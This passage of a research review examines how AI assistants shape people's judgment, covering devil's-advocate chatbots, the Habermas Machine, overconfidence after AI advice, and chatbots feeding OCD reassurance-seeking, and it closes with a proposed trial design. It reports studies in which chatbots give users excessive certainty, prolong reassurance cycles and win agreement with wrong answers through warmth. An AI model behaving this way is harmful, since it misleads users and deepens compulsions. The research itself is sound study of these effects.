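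The devil's advocates may have benefited later. Between the end of the first session and the start of the second, their scores rose slightly on a questionnaire about seeing other people's perspectives in general (d = 0.17). Zhu and colleagues suggest that people forgot the AI's rebuttals sooner than their own arguments. But this analysis was exploratory, the matching essay group had only 10 people left, and the change from the first test to the last was not significant.

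The devil's advocates' feelings towards the other side improved more after a gentler discussion with the AI than after a debate (d = 0.26). The £1 bonus did not improve those feelings, but it slightly raised their empathy (d = 0.28). About 17% of the devil's advocates never argued against the AI. Zhu and colleagues kept these people in the analysis, which probably made playing devil's advocate look less effective than it is.

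Hearing the other side did not make people more open in general. Those who argued their own side shifted on the topic they had discussed but not on three others, and the improvement in their feelings had disappeared by the second session. Zhu and colleagues also counted any movement towards the other side as depolarisation, regardless of which side had better evidence.

### Whether people listen more to an AI

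An opponent can broaden someone's view only if that person listens. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) found in *Receptive to AI* that people may listen more readily to an AI than to a person. They ran four preregistered experiments with more than 2,000 people. Within each experiment, everyone read the same message opposing their own view, and only the supposed author differed. Readers of a message about universal healthcare thought ChatGPT was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either another participant or an expert on the subject.

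In the other two experiments, people were more receptive to a message about vaccination from Bard, an early Google chatbot, than from a social media influencer. They also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side of the gun control debate when the message came from an AI rather than an advocacy group (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). Influencers and advocacy groups have obvious agendas, so these comparisons favour the AI and are weaker evidence than the comparison with an expert.

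But the texts were identical, so the AI seemed fair only because of its label. This appearance of fairness may make people more willing to consider an opposing argument, but it is a poor reason to believe the argument, since whoever runs an assistant can instruct it to take a side.

Other studies disagree about how much the label helps. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets that opposed their politics, and were just as reluctant to read it. Ballot and colleagues found that belief in health conspiracies fell more when people thought they were talking to a human. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that the label made little difference to persuasion. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, as a reader can feel more receptive to a message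 without being more persuaded by it.

People who do listen may lose confidence without changing sides, as in the experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, put the loss at about 4 percentage points among 1,293 people who answered both surveys. They say GPT-4 reduced confidence more reliably than it increased it, which is a more cautious claim than the earlier title makes.

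A small loss of confidence is closer to tolerance for uncertainty than switching sides is. But people can lose confidence because they heard a good objection or because they can't keep up with a fluent opponent. Researchers would have to vary the quality of the objections to tell which is happening.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a common statement

In a group, an AI can also look for something everyone will accept. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, built by a team at Google DeepMind and described by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works in this order:

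1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, each combining the opinions differently.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program holds an election with the predicted rankings and returns the leading drafts. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
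5. Each member privately criticises the winner, and the models use the criticisms to draft and rank a new set.
6. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team, explains that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

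An election of this kind favours whatever most people find acceptable, which suits questions of policy better than questions of fact. Suppose five people discuss whether heavy drinking is harmful. Two say yes, two say no, and one says it harms only people who are already ill. If both pairs prefer the middle statement to their opponents', it beats "yes" and "no" by three votes to two each. The group then adopts a false claim that only one member believed.

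Tessler and colleagues used policy questions and got good results by their own standard. They built the system on Chinchilla, a model now several generations old, and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and could earn a bonus. Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones in about two thirds of cases. Minority opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised ones.

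The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this as

group agreement = difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

Average agreement, measured as the percentage of a group on the majority side minus the percentage on the minority side, rose by about 8 points. A group of five scores 20 points if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining a majority of three in one discussion out of five. In the first set of groups, unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated each other's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

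This measure treats doubt as disagreement. If all five members agree and one then becomes undecided, the score drops from 100 to 80. If all five conclude that nobody knows, the score drops to zero, the same as for an even split. A group would therefore get the worst possible score for correctly concluding that the evidence leaves a question open.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75% after participants heard one another's reasons, though nobody had given them new evidence about prisons.

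A more basic objection is that agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. Such a statement would be a good outcome for an open question, but the machine will produce one only if it predicts that members will vote for it.

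### Assistants that interrupt agreement

Other assistants follow a group's discussion and object when the group seems to be settling too early. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested one in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, using a task with a correct answer. Groups of three had to choose which of three job candidates had the most qualities rated exceptional. For each candidate, every member saw four facts that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. Each person's own facts favoured a different candidate, so the group could identify the right one only by pooling what they knew.

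GPT-5 monitored the chat and scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It stepped in when any score passed 70 out of 100. It was not told which candidate was best. It messaged members privately in some groups and addressed everyone in others.

Without the assistant, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each version of it. This is some of the strongest evidence that an AI can help people combine evidence, because the assistant helped without supplying the answer. But most groups received both summaries and objections, so we can't tell from this trial how much the devil's advocate contributed.

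It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better use of evidence. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with an assistant were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some groups that would otherwise have split two to one for the right candidate may simply have persuaded the third member.

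The data on what people shared are mixed. Groups without help revealed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when the assistant addressed everyone. When it messaged people privately, the average was 1.9. That difference from unaided groups could be due to chance, yet the privately messaged groups succeeded as often as those where the assistant addressed everyone. They also spent less of their discussion repeating facts that everyone already knew.

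If the pooled facts left two candidates tied, the group should conclude that it can't tell which is better. An assistant that encourages agreement might do harm in that case, unless its objections kept the group from settling on one.

An AI devil's advocate may also help a person who already disagrees with the group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups in which a junior member disagreed with the rest. One junior said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision came out the same. These interview comments show how the objections felt, but not whether the groups made better decisions.

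### Whether agreement, warmth and judgment go together

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans, in which chatbots argued against a person's most extreme view on guns, Ukraine, energy or the federal budget. One chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points and asked questions. Both made opinions less extreme than a control chat about firefighters did, and by almost the same amount (d = 0.28 and 0.27). But only the chatbot that acknowledged people's points made them warmer towards those who disagreed with them. On one of the two measures of warmth, the blunt chatbot left people colder than the control chat did.

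Listening also raised people's scores for intellectual humility about the issue (d = 0.26), which included items such as being open to new information that might change their view. But when participants in the second experiment replied to someone else's opinion on a different topic, those who had talked to the listening chatbot wrote no more receptively than the others.

People's feelings can also improve without their opinions changing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers compared each version with a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with people, the gap between their warmth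 towards the two parties shrank by 5.3 points out of 100. When one from their own party disagreed, it shrank by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own side. Neither version made people's own views more or less extreme, and nearly all the effects had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

A change of opinion may last longer. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports a 20-point reduction in polarisation that persisted for a month.

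Two earlier experiments also found that AI affected people's policy positions differently from their attitudes toward opponents. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an assistant suggested messages to one person in a political conversation. Both people became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. When Argyle and colleagues (2025) used AI to persuade people directly, it changed their positions but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they thought opponents should be treated.

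Few of these studies tested how people handle evidence:

| Study | Opinions or agreement | Feelings towards opponents | Handling of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Moved towards the other side | Improved briefly | Not tested |
| Hruschka and Appel | Less extreme | Warmer only if the AI listened | Humility questionnaire only |
| Kim and colleagues | No change | Smaller gap, mostly gone within weeks | Quality of replies only |
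| Tessler and colleagues | More agreement | Not a main outcome | Not tested |
| Córdova and colleagues | More unanimous votes | Not a main outcome | More correct decisions |

How much people change their minds can't fill the last column. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points among people who reflected with an AI's guidance, and by 0.76 and 0.79 in the two comparison groups. The paper treats a change of opinion as neither good nor bad, since either careful thought or steering by the AI could cause it.

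Kim and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring judgment by scoring how fully participants explained themselves and responded to the chatbot's points. People wrote their best replies to a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them, but they were also least willing to discuss politics with that party again.

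## What a ready answer does to the willingness to say "I don't know"

Most people ask an assistant a question, read the reply and move on, often without first trying to answer the question themselves. If they didn't know the answer before, they have one now, but that is an improvement only if the answer is right or they can tell when it's wrong.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, using the film questions mentioned earlier. Everyone got the same six questions about details such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could leave any blank or write "I don't know". Some participants worked alone, and others had help from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would make up its answers, and it was wrong almost every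 time.

In Study 1a, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. From Study 1b on, the researchers showed anyone who asked one of three prerecorded replies, chosen at random. In Study 4, a reply appeared beside every question whether or not the participant wanted it, much as search engines now display AI summaries. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants won or lost 10 cents on each answer they gave.

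| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when an AI was available, whether they had to ask for its answer or saw it automatically. They also felt much more confident. In Study 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

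Among the unpaid participants in Study 3, the share of questions answered wrongly was 47 percentage points higher with AI. About 30 of those points came from questions that people would otherwise have left unanswered, and the other 17 from questions they would have answered correctly.

In Study 3, money raised the share of questions that people with AI declined from 2% to 8%, and they also got more answers right. But paid participants without AI declined 41%. Money increased the share declined by a similar number of percentage points with or without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect when an AI was available.

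### What the AI cost a paid participant

The cost depends on how the researchers counted correct answers. They report each person's proportion of correct answers, apparently out of all six questions, because they conclude from it that people with AI produced fewer correct answers in total. On that reading, average earnings in cents are

6 × 10 × (share correct − share wrong)

In Study 3, paid participants without AI declined 40.7% of the questions and got 26.9% right, so they got 32.4% wrong and lost about 3 cents. Those with AI declined 7.8%, got 16.0% right and 76.2% wrong, and lost about 36 cents. Access to the AI cost them about 33 cents, compared with a base payment of only 30 pence. The same calculation gives 31 cents for Study 2 and 35 cents for Study 4. If the percentages of right answers refer only to the questions people answered, the cost in Study 3 is still about 21 cents.

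Lenient marking made guessing without AI more reasonable than it sounds. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and "a car" counted as correct although the full answer was a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. In Study 3, paid participants without AI were right on about 45% of the questions they answered, close to the 50% needed for guessing to break even, compared with about 17% for those with AI.

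The scores also suggest how much people copied. Two of the 18 recorded replies contained an accepted answer (a white football uniform and a green turtle), so someone who copied every reply could expect to score up to 11%. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11% in Studies 2 to 4.

### Was it sensible to trust the AI?

These experiments used an unreliable tool, and one could object that people usually do well to follow a reliable one. But participants had little reason to expect the tool to be unreliable. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three leading models the six questions in July 2026, all three failed the vehicle question but were often right on the others.

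The researchers reply that they chose an unreliable AI on purpose. Declining fewer questions would have been reasonable if the AI's advice had been good, but it was bad, so they argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the researchers knew the advice was bad and the participants did not. At these stakes, anyone who is more than 50% sure can expect to gain by answering, and paid participants with AI in Study 2 reported an average confidence of about 74 out of 100. If they meant that as a probability, they were right to answer, and their mistake was overconfidence.

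Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people require less certainty before answering when they already have a fluent reply. But the results would look much the same if people required as much certainty as before and only their confidence rose. Comparing people with and without AI who reported the same confidence would partly test this, by showing whether those with AI were less likely to decline to answer.

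The effect of payment is better evidence that people trusted the AI too readily. In Study 3, paid participants asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Being paid gave participants no new information about the AI's reliability, so some of them presumably had doubts that they would have ignored without money at stake.

An AI's track record also had no effect on how far its advice changed people's views of everyday moral dilemmas, according to *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Past performance is a weaker guide to moral questions than to factual ones. But people often can't look up whether an assistant's answer to an open question is right, and there too they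 may settle for one that seems good enough.

The film experiments can't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, or what happens when nobody has the answer. A participant who wrote "I don't know" meant that she didn't know the answer herself. If the woman who drinks wine said that nobody knows whether people her age should stop or cut down, she would be describing the state of research. A confident reply might hide this uncertainty even more easily, since she has no memory of a film to check the reply against.

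### Following an assistant that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a less one-sided design. Each of their questions had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and about two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

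People who had the assistant consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Overall, they got 71% of the questions right when the assistant had the correct answer and 32% when it had the wrong one, compared with 46% for people who worked alone.

Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They add that deferring can be the best choice when the system is better than the user. Even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, people were slightly more accurate on average than people without one. Their accuracy was 71% when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%.

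People's confidence rose more than their accuracy when they used the assistant. Their confidence averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 19 points to 26. In a later experiment that asked for confidence after each question, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been set to give a right or a wrong answer. They were more often right when they felt surer, but their confidence gave them little help in spotting the assistant's mistakes.

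In that later experiment, some people earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the others, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. So they became better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment always combined money with feedback, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Feedback would also be hard to provide on an open question, because nobody can immediately tell the user whether she was right.

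In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for closure were no more likely to consult the assistant, but those who did were more likely to accept its answer (p = 0.036). It would make sense for a ready answer to appeal most to people who dislike having none, but the result could be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave tested many such relationships. They also didn't measure whether people declined to answer.

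### Better scores and inflated self-estimates

People can also misjudge how well they have done with an AI over a whole test. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5 right. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the apparent gain of 3.5 questions is only approximate.

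Much of the overestimate may have come from trusting ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people who used it, but they thought it would have scored 17.7, so they overrated it by about as much as they overrated themselves. They also guessed that they would have scored 11.6 without it, about two more than the earlier sample did, so they were probably somewhat overconfident already.

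People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that people also overestimated their scores in a second experiment with 452 participants.

People who use AI do not overestimate their scores on every test. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test and, on average, underestimated them. People who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 questions, and people who had worked without AI by 0.93, but the differences between the study's five groups could easily be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. The results may differ from those on the law-school questions because those questions are hard, and people tend to overestimate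 themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones.

### Checking the answer elsewhere

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can usually check it within seconds. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people do in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were right and three wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

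Many people still followed wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked everything, partly because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never felt a need to check. Neither habit focuses checking on the doubtful answers. Someone who always checks will catch more mistakes but will also spend time on correct answers.

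Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so checking them would often have helped. But participants received 10 pence for each question they answered, right or wrong, which gave them little reason to spend time checking. People may check more when they have something to lose from a wrong answer.

A warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. People who consulted another AI were right more often, but people who searched the web were not. Because people chose where to look, this doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check. A second AI may also be less useful on open questions. If both assistants learned from the same one-sided sources, the user could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

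Even a correct answer may need checking again later. For one of the six questions, participants had to name the country with the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but it had changed to Guyana by the time the paper came out.

### Why reassurance doesn't last

One answer is never enough for some people. Suppose the woman who drinks wine lies awake worrying that last night's glass has damaged her heart. An assistant tells her this is very unlikely, and she feels better. An hour later she wonders whether she should have mentioned that her heart was racing, so she asks again.

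Clinicians call this reassurance-seeking. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, describes it as a cycle in which doubt leads to a question, the answer brings relief, and the doubt returns as the relief fades. The worried drinker already has the information she needs, but she can't bear the small remaining chance that something is wrong, and no further answer can remove it. This is the intolerance of uncertainty that the clinical questionnaire measures.

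Reassurance can keep the problem going because the user credits the answer with making her safe. She never finds out that she would have been fine without asking, or that she could have coped with not knowing. Reassurance also tends to lose its effect, so she may need more of it to get the same relief.

The cycle is a central feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing intrusive thoughts (obsessions) and try to relieve the distress with repeated actions (compulsions). Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. In the main psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without carrying out the compulsion. According to a leading theory, they improve because they learn that the disaster they expected doesn't happen, and they can learn this only if they stay uncertain long enough to notice.

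Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots may interrupt this learning. Relatives hesitate, get tired of the question or refuse to answer it again, which leaves the patient alone with the doubt for a while. A chatbot addresses the exact fear immediately, as many times as the patient asks, and the patient can rephrase the question until the answer sounds certain enough. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a person who behaved this way would do the same harm, and that a chatbot that hedges more should do less. They present this as a hypothesis, since no study had yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning.

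### Whether chatbots feed the cycle

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts mentioning AI from an online forum about OCD. In 31, people described using AI in their compulsions, mostly to get reassurance, confess or have a decision made for them. Several knew that this was a compulsion and asked how to stop. One wrote that their friends probably thought they had improved, because they now asked ChatGPT their questions instead. Another found ChatGPT harder to resist than Google because it could address the details of any worry.

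These posts show that some people use chatbots this way, but not how many do or whether their OCD gets worse as a result. Barkhuff picked the posts with a keyword search and sorted them alone, and people who feel fine about their chatbot have less reason to post. Even so, a few posters said AI reassurance helped them. Barkhuff also describes interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health support. They reported a lot of help, but none mentioned having OCD.

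*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes in more detail how the habit can develop, through the clinical case of a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. The woman, whom Armstrong calls Hailey, started using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024 because her boss recommended it. Over the next two years, she also began asking it what a boyfriend's messages meant, whether graduate schools would accept her and whether she and an ex-boyfriend would get back together.

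She used the chatbot more when her life was uncertain. She could go for days without it in calm periods, but consulted it several times a day after a breakup or while waiting for a decision. Asking it to predict the outcome of her applications made her more distressed, yet she found it hard to stop. Because she knew that chatbots flatter people, she told it to be blunt, and then sought reassurance that it was, asking, "Are you just saying that?"

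Hailey had written essays easily at university but now stared at a blank screen. When asked whether she had lost ability or confidence, she decided it was mainly confidence. Armstrong had no before-and-after tests to settle this, and she notes that a single case can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used it.

Anxiety may be more a cause of relying on AI than a result of it. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Those who were more anxious or depressed were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This counts against a strong version of the reassurance theory. However, the study looked at dependence on AI in general, and the harm might be limited to people who keep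 asking about the same fear.

None of these studies measured intolerance of uncertainty before and after people used a chatbot, which would test the theory much more directly. If the theory is right, intolerance scores should rise over weeks of unlimited reassurance, even though each conversation leaves people calmer.

### Assistants that withhold reassurance

Some assistants already withhold reassurance, but inconsistently. One person in Barkhuff's sample reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another said that an AI had encouraged their compulsions.

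Wang tested this more systematically by giving four models 360 messages adapted from Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance. GPT-5.4 then judged all the replies, including its own.

| Share of replies | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave too much certainty | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Kept the user engaged in more analysis | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
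| Admitted what the model couldn't know | 53% | 38% | 17% | 24% |
| Pointed out the reassurance-seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

A user who was leaving a ten-year relationship asked Claude to confirm that this wasn't a mistake. Claude replied that it couldn't, and that the need for outside approval might be part of the problem. All four models could evidently respond this way, but in most replies they did not. GPT-5.4 and Claude also tended to invite further discussion, which could prolong the cycle even when they gave no verdict.

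The figures for excessive certainty are hard to interpret, because a firm answer is sometimes correct. In one test message, the user feared that worrying about motor neurone disease could cause it. GPT-5.4 said it couldn't, and the judge counted this as excessive certainty. Yet a vague answer would have been misleading and might have frightened the user more. Wang's test also used single exchanges, while the harm is supposed to come from repetition. No real users took part, so the test can't show how anyone felt or behaved afterwards.

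An assistant could avoid this conflict by treating a repeated question differently from a new one. When the worried drinker first asks about last night's glass, it should tell her plainly that serious harm is very unlikely. If she asks the same thing a fifth time, it could point out that she already has the answer and that hearing it again probably won't help for long. Barkhuff similarly suggests that chatbots might decline to answer questions that people keep repeating, and also proposes pausing conversations that have gone on for hours.

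This would be difficult to get right. A person may repeat a question because her symptoms have changed, and silence could then be dangerous. She can also start a new conversation or switch to another assistant, where her fifth request looks like the first. Zaboski and colleagues warn that a source that never answers isn't ideal either, and that deciding how much to hold back takes clinical judgment.

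They propose experiments that would vary how certain, fast and specific the reassurance is while keeping its source the same. If patients learned less from exposure after instant, confident replies than after slow, hedged ones, developers would know better what to change. Researchers testing OCD treatments have a more immediate reason to ask participants about chatbot use, because a patient who seems not to respond to exposure therapy may be asking an AI for reassurance between sessions.

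## Designing a trial that separates gains from dependence

None of the experiments described so far tested people several weeks later, without the assistant, on new open questions and checked whether their answers fitted the evidence. Such a trial would need a few thousand people but no new technology. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups, give them a weekly practice session on disputed questions for three weeks, and test them before the practice, just after it and a month later.

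### Four groups

| Group | Help during practice | What the group adds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | None | Shows how much people improve through practice alone |
| Two-sided text | A page setting out the evidence on each side | Compared with no help, shows the effect of the information |
| Ordinary assistant | A chatbot with no special instructions | Compared with the text, shows the effect of conversation |
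| Judgment assistant | The same chatbot, instructed to help people weigh the evidence themselves | Compared with the ordinary assistant, shows the effect of its design |

Without the text group, researchers couldn't tell whether people had benefited from the conversation or just from the facts in it. These effects can differ a lot, as in the experiments on new conspiracy theories, where a dialogue changed people's beliefs but a list of facts barely did. For a fair comparison, both assistants should work from the studies that the text describes.

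The two assistants should also be as alike as possible in other ways. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), a classroom experiment, is a good example. It compared a Socratic chatbot with a general one that had the same underlying language model, essay editor and buttons, and the researchers introduced both as "the chatbot".

Every group should get the same amount of time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that AI can change both how much people learn per minute and how many minutes they spend. If one group finishes early, the trial can't separate these effects. Fixed sessions measure only learning per minute, so the trial would not show whether people at home would put up with an assistant that makes them think.

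The no-help group is the hardest to maintain, because its members can open ChatGPT at home. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, one group for two weeks and the other for a single day. They blocked the comparison group for a day, rather than not at all, to make participants less likely to guess the expected result and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. The study measured loneliness and social life, not reasoning, but the same software could keep other assistants out of the practice sessions and tests. Between sessions, researchers could record people's AI use instead of blocking it.

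### Settled, mixed and unanswerable questions

Each test would include questions the evidence has settled (such as whether heavy drinking is harmful), questions on which the evidence is mixed, and questions nobody can answer yet. None of the topics would have come up in the practice sessions.

Participants would answer each question with a probability, "I don't know", or "nobody knows yet". The last two would be separate options because a person may not know something that experts do.

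Including questions with settled answers would help identify participants who have merely learned to doubt everything. This is a risk because some conversations in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* lowered people's confidence regardless of the evidence.

For the mixed questions, researchers could invent treatments and write short summaries of imaginary studies. They would then know how much weight each study deserves and could calculate the right probability, as in the earlier example where two conflicting studies justified a belief of 60%. Participants also couldn't look up the answer. The evidence should support figures like 30% or 70%, so that someone who answers 50% to everything scores badly.

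The unanswerable questions must still cover real topics, because they test whether participants recognise the limits of actual research. A panel of experts would have to agree on the questions shortly before each test, in case a new trial had just reported results.

### Taking the assistant away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known precedent for an unaided test, a tutoring trial with nearly a thousand students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school and spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics topics in autumn 2023. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a third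 practised without AI.

| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

If the trial had ended after the practice problems, both tools would have looked successful. The students' own assessments were also unreliable, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

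GPT Tutor avoided the harm but produced no gain, although people often cite it as proof that good design solves the problem. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that GPT Tutor's users did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone. If users of a judgment assistant only matched the no-help group, the assistant would likewise have done no damage and taught them nothing.

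Later studies suggest that the loss isn't limited to mathematics. In a third experiment by Liu and colleagues, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions. Those who had lost access to GPT-5 got 76% right, compared with 89% for those who had worked without it (d = −0.42). The control group had a sidebar of test-taking tips that also disappeared before the final questions, so losing a familiar screen can't easily explain the gap. But the researchers tested people immediately, when those who had lost the AI may still have been adjusting. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested retention after 48 hours and again found better work with ChatGPT but poorer retention, in a small sample of 55 students.

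Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the labs allowed AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students from those labs scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead. The later gain is less certain because, with groups of about 105, chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 0.27 standard deviations in a simple comparison.

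The difference may come from what the students were learning. A clear explanation helps someone understand gene editing, and explaining concepts was the most common use of ChatGPT in the study, but learning to solve equations requires solving some. Weighing conflicting studies probably takes both explanation and practice, so it is hard to predict what effect an ordinary assistant would have in the trial.

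Students who used AI to do the work for them submitted better essays in the first session, but had lost that advantage a week later when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use AI, so other differences between them could explain the result. The later test also covered the same subject as the first session, so it measured what students remembered. A test of judgment has to use new topics.

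#### What four weeks of practice did

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for the whole trial. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In every session they judged four items alone, discussed the same four with an AI system based on GPT-4o, then judged new items alone.

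Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the AI than before using it, but their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell only on the fake items. A test using only real news would have shown no decline, which is another reason to include more than one kind of question.

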